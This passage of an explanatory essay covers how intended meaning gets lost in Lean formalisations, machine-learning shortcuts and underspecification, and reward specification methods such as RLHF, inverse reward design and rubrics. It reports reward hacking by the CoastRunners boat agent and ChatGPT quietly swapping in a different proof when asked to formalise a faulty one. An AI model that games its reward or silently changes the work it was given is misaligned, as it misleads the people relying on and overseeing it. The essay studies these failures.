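|---|---|---|
| Translation: the informal statement is clear, but the Lean version doesn't match it | 252 | A definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, which no polynomial satisfied |
| Underspecified: the informal statement leaves out something experts take for granted | 23 | A question about every *N* that was meant only for large *N* |
| Source: the informal statement is itself not what its author intended | 16 | "Chromatic number ℵ₀" where it should have been "at most ℵ₀" |

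The mistake about odd coefficients came from a convention in Lean. We normally say that *x* + 1 has two coefficients, both 1. Lean gives every polynomial an endless list of coefficients, which are all zero beyond the highest power of *x*. Zero is even, so no polynomial in Lean can have only odd coefficients. The contributor knew what an odd coefficient was and wrote a definition that looked right.

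The problem in the source example required a graph in which every subgraph of a certain size has chromatic number exactly ℵ₀, the infinity of the whole numbers. No graph can meet this condition, because removing all the lines from such a subgraph leaves another of the same size that needs only one colour.

Translation errors are the easiest to fix because contributors can compare the Lean version with a clear original. To fix errors at the other levels, they need to know what mathematicians in that field usually assume, so these errors may also be more likely to go unnoticed. Correcting them can improve the original. For example, after several attempts to formalise problem 978, its wording gained three conditions, including that a number *k* isn't a power of two.

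People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution to the project for errors, increasingly with help from AI. Contributors can also test definitions using small supporting facts, which make up more than a third of the collection. For example, trying to prove that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition at once.

The project also regularly has automated provers, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mainly find misformalisations. Mistakes often make a hard problem easy, which is also why so many of Aletheia's correct answers were to unintended problems. An easy proof of a supposedly hard problem is therefore a sign that the statement contains a mistake.

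But some mistakes don't make a problem any easier. When the project audited 100 of its statements, chosen at random from those that weren't open problems, it found at least 14 were unfaithful. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. A prover is unlikely to expose mistakes like these seven, because a proof of such a statement wouldn't look suspicious.

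The collection has an error rate of 14% even with expert review, because each statement has to match the meaning of a sentence exactly and a small slip is enough to fail. These mistakes differ from the disputes about vehicles in the park, because once someone points out that zero is even, or that an empty list passes, everybody agrees that the statement was wrong and usually agrees how to correct it. The intended meaning was definite enough to write down, but it was hard to notice that the first attempt had not captured it.

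### What a checked proof leaves open

Checking a statement before anyone has proved it helps when a proof arrives. In 2026, OpenAI settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The theorem it proved in Lean was already stated in *Formal Conjectures*, apart from technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof.

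OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary mathematical language. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it doesn't confirm the written proof, because the two differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so its bound is weaker. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both its form and the argument for it. The paper doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong.

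They show how such a mismatch can arise with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a version in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean rightly accepted the new proof, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

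A proof in Lean shows that a formal statement is true, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Anyone who wants to learn from the written argument has to check that argument too.

### Can a program resolve every ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a piece of mathematics has a faithful translation. Their example begins with a textbook that lists polynomials in the variables *n*, *x*₁, ..., *x*ₖ. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers:

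*p*(*n*, *x*₁, ..., *x*ₖ) = 0

The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but it makes sense only if *N* exists. Suppose the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. We can solve the equation for any *n* by setting *x*₁ to *n* and *x*₂ to 0. There is no *n* without a solution, so *N* and *r* are undefined. Lean can still accept a careless translation, because its standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, so the equation becomes 4 = 4, which Lean accepts.

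A translator that never made this mistake would have to determine whether *N* exists for any polynomial in the list. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this is impossible when there are at least nine *x* variables. The proof encodes computer programs as polynomials. For any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. So *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

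Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will stop (the halting problem). Even a device that answered this question for any single input wouldn't be enough, because we might have to try infinitely many inputs before we could conclude that the program always stops. Bastounis and colleagues then make the definition of *N* more complicated, which raises the difficulty without limit, and conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

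That conclusion applies only to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It doesn't affect a translator that sometimes answers "unknown", and in many cases the answer is easy to find, as with *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. The translator could also add the condition "if there is such an *n*" before the equation, which Lean would accept whether or not *N* exists. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the condition changes the text, since the author took it for granted that *N* exists. But the condition would let readers see what the author had assumed.

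The theorem also doesn't really address how to find out what someone meant. The author of the textbook may know exactly what the definition of *N* means and have no idea whether the number exists. People who ask for software or state a conjecture can usually recognize a wrong answer but have trouble writing a definition that excludes it. Someone who hears that an empty list passes can immediately say that it shouldn't, without solving a hard mathematical problem first.

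Translations into Lean mostly go wrong for more ordinary reasons. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks, producing about 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Members of the Lean community soon found serious mistakes. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one formalisation without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models.

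How much people need to check depends on what they want to know. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean runs to 13 million lines, which nobody is likely to read in full. The theorem itself takes one line: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Someone who only wants to know whether it is true can read the formal version of that line and the few definitions it uses, and let Lean check the rest. But every definition and theorem in a translated textbook is supposed to match the original, so somebody who understands the book has to compare them one by one.

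## Why do examples not settle which rule was intended?

People who can't write an exact specification can label some examples instead and let a program find a rule that fits them. But unless the examples cover every possible input, more than one rule will fit. In a very small version of the task with stars and moons, we can count all the rules.

### 256 rules

Suppose the pictures differ in only three ways. The shape is a star or a moon, it is large or small, and it appears either in a corner where stars appeared in training or in one where moons did. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible pictures. A rule assigns "star" or "moon" to each of them, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

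If the training set contains only large stars in the stars' corners and small moons in the moons' corners, it covers two of the eight possible pictures, however many copies it has of each. It determines a rule's answers for those two pictures and leaves the other six answers free, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit it perfectly. Three of these rules use a single feature (shape, size or position).

| Picture | Sorting by shape | Sorting by size | Sorting by location |
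|---|---|---|---|
| Large star, stars' corners (in training) | star | star | star |
| Small moon, moons' corners (in training) | moon | moon | moon |
| Large star, moons' corners | star | star | moon |
| Small star, stars' corners | star | moon | star |
| Small star, moons' corners | star | moon | moon |
| Large moon, stars' corners | moon | star | star |
| Large moon, moons' corners | moon | star | moon |
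| Small moon, stars' corners | moon | moon | star |

For each picture missing from training, 32 of the 64 rules give "star" and 32 give "moon". If you take any rule that fits the training set and change its answer for that picture, you get another rule that fits equally well. The 64 rules therefore form 32 pairs that differ only on that picture, so a vote among them would always be a tie.

One small star in the moons' corners, labelled "star", would rule out two of the three single-feature rules. Sorting by size and sorting by location would both label it "moon", so only sorting by shape would still fit. A large star in the moons' corners would rule out location but not size, and a million more large stars in their usual corners would rule out none of the three. So the choice of examples can matter more than their number. But somebody has to think of size and location as possible mistakes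 before choosing such an example, and a person who sees at once that the task is about shape may not think of them.

The extra star also settles less than it seems to. It cuts the number of rules that fit from 64 to 32, as any new picture would have done. For each of the five remaining pictures, half of those rules say it is a star and half say it is a moon. One of the 32 rules sorts by shape, except that it calls large moons in the stars' corners stars. We ignore that rule because we prefer rules that use one feature. Someone with no preference among rules would need labels for all eight pictures, and would then have nothing left to predict. Labelling every image is impossible with real images, because even 100 black or white pixels can form 2^100 different images.

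### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner that treats all rules alike can never go beyond its data. It can repeat the labels it has seen, but for any new case, half the rules that fit the examples include it and half exclude it. To choose between them, the learner needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as any basis for preferring one rule to another apart from whether they fit the examples. People in the number game had such a bias when they preferred "powers of two" to "powers of two except 32". Mitchell suggested that a useful bias could come from several sources, including knowledge of the subject, the purpose of the rule, and knowledge of who supplied the examples.

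David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, compares learners that do have a bias. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learners have the same average error on inputs outside their training set. With two possible labels, that error is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These features again give eight kinds of input, and so 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose we have tasted six of the eight kinds and want to predict whether the other two are tasty. Four rules fit what we have tasted. Whatever we predict, we will get both kinds right under one of these rules, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth.

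The result also applies to choosing between learning methods. Researchers often do this by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the training examples and keeping the method that predicts them best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the method that predicts them worst would do just as well on average over all problems.

Critics object to the assumption that all problems are equally likely, because it makes examples useless as evidence. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little significance in the finding that all learners are equal in a universe where learning is impossible. They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need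 the assumption: every learner that relies on data alone does badly on some problem where another learner does well.

Wolpert replies that the theorem was never meant to recommend the assumption. He adds that even if real problems aren't all equally likely, this doesn't justify any particular method. We would also need a reason to think the method suits the problems we actually meet.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, try to supply one. They measure the complexity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random data almost never has a short program. If we label pictures by tossing a coin, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the list of labels can produce it is at most about 1 in 500,000. The labels in real datasets can be compressed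 far more than this, and neural networks also favour simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs preferred correct labels to random ones even on tables about airline delays. The language model GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probabilities than complex ones, and untrained language models showed a similar preference.

This evidence comes from past datasets, so it can't satisfy someone who doubts that the past is any guide to the future. For everyone else, it is a good explanation of why machine learning works at all. But we can't use a preference for simplicity to work out whether somebody wanted to sort by shape, size or location, because all three are equally simple in the table.

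Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules the user considers worth trying. Learning theory can then show that, given enough data, a method will do about as well as the best rule in that set. If the candidates are the three single-feature rules, one small star in the moons' corners is enough to find the intended one. The theory can't show that the set contains the intended rule, so the user still has to judge whether it does.

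### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in the 1950s with an example about emeralds. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before *t* is blue.

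Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that Goodman argued this by introducing a partner, "bleen", with the colours swapped. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Nothing in the grammar or meaning of the words shows which language is the right one to start from.

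Goodman's solution was to go by past practice. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better-entrenched terms. W. V. Quine gave a different answer, based on similarity. Two green emeralds seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense of similarity one of our "animal endowments" and suggests that natural selection produced it because it led to successful predictions. This sense changes as people grow up, and science eventually replaces much of it.

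Neither answer proves that the next emerald will be green. All our past predictions and all of our evolution came before *t*, so animals that expected grue things would have survived just as well until now. But both answers are more useful for working out what somebody meant. That question, like Kripke's puzzle about "quus", is about a person, and people who set tasks have the same entrenched words and much the same sense of similarity as everyone else. Knowing that people usually think in terms of shape is enough to guess that they want stars sorted by shape.

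A neural network that starts with random settings has neither people's words nor their sense of similarity. Its input is a list of pixels, each with a fixed position, so "bright in the top right corner" is easy to define, while "star-shaped, wherever it is" takes a much longer definition. Location is therefore a simple property for the network, much as "green" is for people, and shape is a complicated one, like "grue".

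### What breaks the tie in practice

A network always ends up with one rule, even when others fit the examples equally well. Researchers call everything that makes a learner prefer one of these rules over the others its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of this bias: the network's architecture, its training data, its objective and the optimisation method.

The architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts. In a fully connected network, such as the one that sorted stars and moons by location, each pixel position has its own adjustable numbers, so location is easy to use. Location is harder to use in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. This arrangement suits photographs so well that convolutional networks can fill in missing parts of a picture without training on any other pictures.

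The training data can favour a rule that nobody wanted. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, and it may then miss a cow on a beach. More photographs from the same source will mostly show cows on grass too. Changing the data helps if somebody knows what to change. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a task where a model judges whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. In the original data, problems with more rules were more likely to have the answer "yes" (a correlation of 0.28). The researchers added examples with roughly the opposite correlation, which reduced the overall correlation to 0.02. The model could no longer gain much by counting rules, though more complicated shortcuts may have remained.

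The objective is the score that a network is trained to improve. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a network can predict almost every label from location, the penalty is close to zero, and also learning about shape would hardly reduce it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a modified objective that can force a network to use all the available information.

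Optimisation adjusts the network's numbers to improve the score. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many small adjustments, each based on a few examples, and tends to find simple rules first. Larger adjustments favour simple patterns that many examples share, while smaller ones make it easier to learn complex patterns or memorise individual examples.

These four sources interact in ways that are hard to predict. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) looked for where in an image model a shortcut forms and found that it wasn't in any single layer. Earlier layers mostly picked up the misleading feature, and later layers mostly lost the intended one. The dataset and architecture strongly affected where the network picked up the misleading feature, while the optimiser had more to do with how it lost the intended one.

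What the person wanted can influence the result only through choices such as the network's architecture and optimiser. Most people who train networks choose these because they work well on i.i.d. tests, where a shortcut can score as well as the intended solution.

### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how arbitrary the final choice can be. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image network, on the photographs in the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and other chance details of training. On ImageNet's own test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7%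 and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered pictures.

The copies had learned different rules, although their scores on the ordinary test pictures were almost identical. On average, two copies gave different answers to 16% of those pictures. They disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

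Language models varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model called BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for other jobs, and compared the results with the share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so the versions differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

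D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different rules that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which each infected person infects others and the number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of

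β − 1/*D*

per day. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or *D* separately. If β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the growth rate is 0.2, and about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak. If β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, the growth rate is also 0.2, but the peak is below 5%. A forecaster with only the early data can't tell which of these epidemics is under way.

Sometimes the shortcut fits the data better than the intended rule. One skin cancer detector learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches in its training photographs. The ink could reflect things the doctors knew that weren't visible in the picture, so ignoring it would have lowered the detector's score on an i.i.d. test. A better bias would be enough to fix the problem with stars and moons, because shape and location fit those examples equally well. But a learner that gets better at fitting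 the skin photographs will rely more on the ink.

The abstract says that such models can behave very differently "in deployment domains", but the evidence comes from tests designed to imitate conditions of use, such as tests on photographs of eyes taken with an unfamiliar type of camera, not from everyday use. Still, the tests show that models with equal scores can learn different rules.

### Do scale and broad pretraining help?

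Since these 2020 models, developers have trained much larger ones on huge collections of text and images before adapting them to particular tasks. This first stage, called pretraining, might give a model something like the human prior, because people's writing and pictures are full of the categories people use.

D'Amour and colleagues already had some evidence that this helps, from tests of 30 copies of a larger image network first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. These copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for copies of the smaller network, and disagreed about 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 51%. But they all started from the same pretrained network, which probably made them more alike. Even so, their scores varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test.

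*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) isolates the effect of pretraining more clearly. The task was to tell cats from dogs in photographs where the animal's colour was a misleading clue. A small network trained from scratch relied on colour, while the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet relied more on whether the animal was a cat or a dog. But ImageNet includes labelled cats and dogs, so pretraining had already taught the network the distinction it needed. We can't tell from this result how much pretraining would help with a category that was absent from the pretraining data.

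Making a language model larger seems to help little when the examples it learns from favour the wrong rule. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion adjustable numbers, all trained on the same example conversations after pretraining. These conversations contained accidental patterns. For example, replies to requests with the words "Write a Python function" tended to leave out the usual friendly opening, and replies in Malay or Indonesian tended to be short. All three versions learned these patterns. The smallest learned them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

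We should expect this if the problem is more like the ink marks than the stars and moons. A larger model may be better at predicting which rules people find plausible, and this can break a tie between rules that fit the examples equally well. But there was no tie in Tülu's example conversations, because short replies in Malay matched the examples better than long ones. Somebody who noticed the pattern could have added longer Malay replies, just as one small star in the moons' corners can rule out sorting by size and location.

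Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked language models to predict students' grades from details of their lives, without any examples. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as they reasoned longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. Where accuracy fell, the predictions shifted away from hours of study, which predicted grades, towards sleep and stress, which had little to do with them.

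Shortcuts also remained common in models that answer questions about photographs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real images and tested 15 such models on them, and even the best model often relied on the patterns. Further training on artificial examples made models less likely to rely on misleading patterns that weren't in those examples, but it also lowered their overall performance. This may be because the shortcuts usually lead to the right answer. Most cows do stand on grass, so a model that stops using grass as a clue will sometimes miss a cow that is hard to see.

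## How do machines estimate the intended solution from examples and judgements?

Many rules can fit the same few examples, so a program that learns from examples needs more information about what the person wanted. Sources include knowledge of what people usually want, people's judgements of what the program does, and written goals.

### One example in a spreadsheet

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, fills in a column after the user types an entry or two. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* describes a user whose Social Security numbers lack hyphens. The user types the first one as 123-45-6789, and Excel offers to format the rest.

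*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) explains a method for generating string-processing programs from examples. Gulwani had studied online help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples, and experts often needed several attempts to get it right. One user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from longer strings. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after a square bracket, but some rows had no bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after, which failed on a row containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????, and the user was satisfied.

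A stricter program would have accepted only digits in place of the question marks. The user didn't have to choose between the two programs, because both gave the same results on every row. This makes FlashFill's problem easier than most learning problems, since the program has to do what the user intended only on the rows in the spreadsheet.

A machine can still infer the wrong solution from an example. Singh and Gulwani describe such a case in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*. A user has a column of men's names and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "M" must be fixed text, because "Roger" contains no "M". But the "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text, the first letter of the name in lower case, or the last letter of the name.

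| Name | "r" is fixed text | "r" is the first letter | "r" is the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger (the example) | Mr. Roger | Mr. Roger | Mr. Roger |
| Simon | Mr. Simon | Ms. Simon | Mn. Simon |
| Benjamin | Mr. Benjamin | Mb. Benjamin | Mn. Benjamin |
| John | Mr. John | Mj. John | Mn. John |

FlashFill finds such programs by working backwards from the output. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to cut it into pieces. For each piece, FlashFill lists the ways to produce it, either by inserting fixed text or by copying part of the input. It can locate a part of the input by counting characters or by a pattern, such as "the first capital letter". There are more than 1,000 ways to get the "r" from the name and more than 10,000 ways to get "Roger", so over ten million programs fit this one example.

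The 256 ways of cutting up the output use only 45 different pieces, so FlashFill stores the options for each piece once instead of writing out every program. If the user gives a second example, FlashFill keeps the programs that fit both. If no single program fits every example, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that separates them, such as whether a date contains slashes or dots.

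The machine then has to rank the remaining programs. Gulwani's first ranking put simpler programs first, using hand-written rules about what counts as simple. Such rules are hard to get right. Treating a single letter as fixed text works for "Mr. Roger", but it fails when the user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because the next name, Louis Johnson, then becomes "M.Johnson" instead of "L.Johnson".

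Singh and Gulwani therefore used machine learning to derive the ranking from tasks with known answers. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the average number of examples a user had to give fell from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks. According to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017), Microsoft had refused to release FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

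That paper describes a later version of the software that, given the example of "Rebecca" becoming "Dr. Rebecca", still turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". Learning which kinds of program people usually want didn't fix this, but looking at what the program did with the name helped more. The faulty program reads the R of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once as part of the name, and programs that people want seldom do that. The researchers also favoured programs whose outputs resembled each other or familiar things such as names, cities and dates.

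The user supplies no more information in any of these versions. They do better because they have a better prior, like the one that leads people to say "powers of two" in the number game.

When the prior isn't enough and the remaining programs disagree about a cell, Gulwani's prototype fills in the top-ranked answer and highlights the cell for the user to check. TiCoder later did something similar for ordinary code. Gulwani's prototype can also flag likely mistakes in the examples. When a user typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, no sensible program fitted both that row and the others, so the prototype asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J."

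### Judgements in place of a written goal

FlashFill needs a user who can type the right answer. People can't always demonstrate the behaviour they want, especially to a machine whose body is nothing like theirs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. This doesn't require demonstrations, but someone has to supply a reward function, which scores how well the program is doing.

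In the game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its points, assuming the score would reflect how well it raced. The boat ended up circling in a lagoon, where it hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

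Most people see at once that the boat is supposed to finish the race, but the reward didn't include that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as the normal situation. It assumes that the designer's true reward is "too complex to codify exactly", so the program has to work with an approximation. This assumption closely resembles the second step of Geirhos and colleagues' claim, and it too comes without an argument. The boat race doesn't seem an especially good example, since a programmer could reward progress around the course.

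Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with people's choices between short video clips. Three processes run side by side:

1. The program acts in a simulated world and adjusts its behaviour to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
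3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict rewards that agree with the person's choices.

The reward model never sees a score from the person, so it needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here *r*(A) is the total predicted reward for clip A, and P(A over B) is the probability that the person prefers A to B. If *r*(A) is 2 and *r*(B) is 1, the probability is 1/(1 + *e*^−1), or about 73%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 3, it is about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every clip's reward would not change the probabilities. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

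Training adjusts *r* to make the person's choices more probable. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the first example, the penalty is 0.3 if the person picks A and 1.3 if the person picks B, so picking B moves the two predictions closer together by more than picking A moves them apart. The formula implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one clip is much better, but people do make mistakes, so the researchers allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

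On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as programs given the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Qbert, for example, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they considered much less elegant.

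The comparison was informal, and the researchers who judged it had also given the feedback. The hand-written reward was only a few lines long. It multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that depended on the robot's height and two other quantities. So the experiment shows that people could convey what a good backflip looks like more quickly by choosing between clips than by writing a formula, not that a backflip is impossible to formalise.

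The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI companies used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

### A written goal as evidence

A written reward function contains useful information even if it has mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those things and tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice hadn't thought about. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

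The method relies on the following assumption about how designers choose rewards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

To find *V*, we take the behaviour that the written reward would produce in the environment the designer had in mind, and score it with the true reward. The number β represents the designer's skill. When β is large, the designer is very likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment. We then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

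Suppose one possible true reward ignores lava and another heavily penalises it. Alice's maps contain no lava, so *V* is the same under both, and she was equally likely to write the reward she did in either case. Her written reward therefore doesn't distinguish between them, just as "8, 10, 12" didn't distinguish between "going up in twos" and "increasing" for Wason's students. The robot can then treat Alice's view of lava as unknown.

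The robot then needs a way to act on that uncertainty. Suppose the route across the lava takes 5 steps, the detour takes 9, and each step loses the robot a point. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 points. These values average 0, so a robot that chose by average score would still take the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the best worst case instead. The worst case is −105 for the lava and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

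In tests on small grid maps, this cautious robot mostly avoided the lava, even when it had no category for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both it and a robot that took the reward literally did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements.

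The same reasoning could apply to CoastRunners. If boats that scored well also raced well wherever the designer had looked, the choice of points as a reward is equally good evidence that the designer wanted high scores or that the designer wanted good racing. A cautious program would then look for behaviour that achieves both. Fuller treats the law against sleeping in stations similarly, since his judge considers what kind of situation the rule was for.

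The experiments were simple and used a simulated designer, so they don't show how well the assumption fits real designers' mistakes. The robot also needs a set of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer.

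### Principles and rubrics

The robot on the grid has only the information about lava that its designer provides. Language models are trained on a huge amount of writing about what people find dangerous, rude or useful, so developers can give them goals in ordinary words.

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI. They wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on its choices instead of on people's judgements about harm.

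Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is much longer. It has a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains the reasons behind what Anthropic wants and leaves Claude to apply them. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording, the explanations and what Claude understands of Anthropic's broader intentions. This is a lot like inverse reward design, but with a written document in place of the reward function and a language model in place of the equations.

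Computers used to be unable to follow the instruction "Call it a star if it looks like a star", but a language model that accepts images can. The instruction still isn't a formal rule, because it leaves the model to judge what looks like a star. The person who wrote it can only find out how the model judges by trying cases.

Rubrics divide one large judgement into many small ones. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well AI models answer questions about health, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 conversations. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used similar checklists to train models, and developers used this approach more widely in 2025 and 2026. A typical score is the points an answer earns divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points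 for advising the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for using plain language. An answer that meets every criterion except asking when the pain began scores 15/20, or 0.75.

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, because a doctor can read it and object to an item. But like a specification, it can be incomplete. An answer could earn all 20 points and still recommend a dangerous dose of aspirin.

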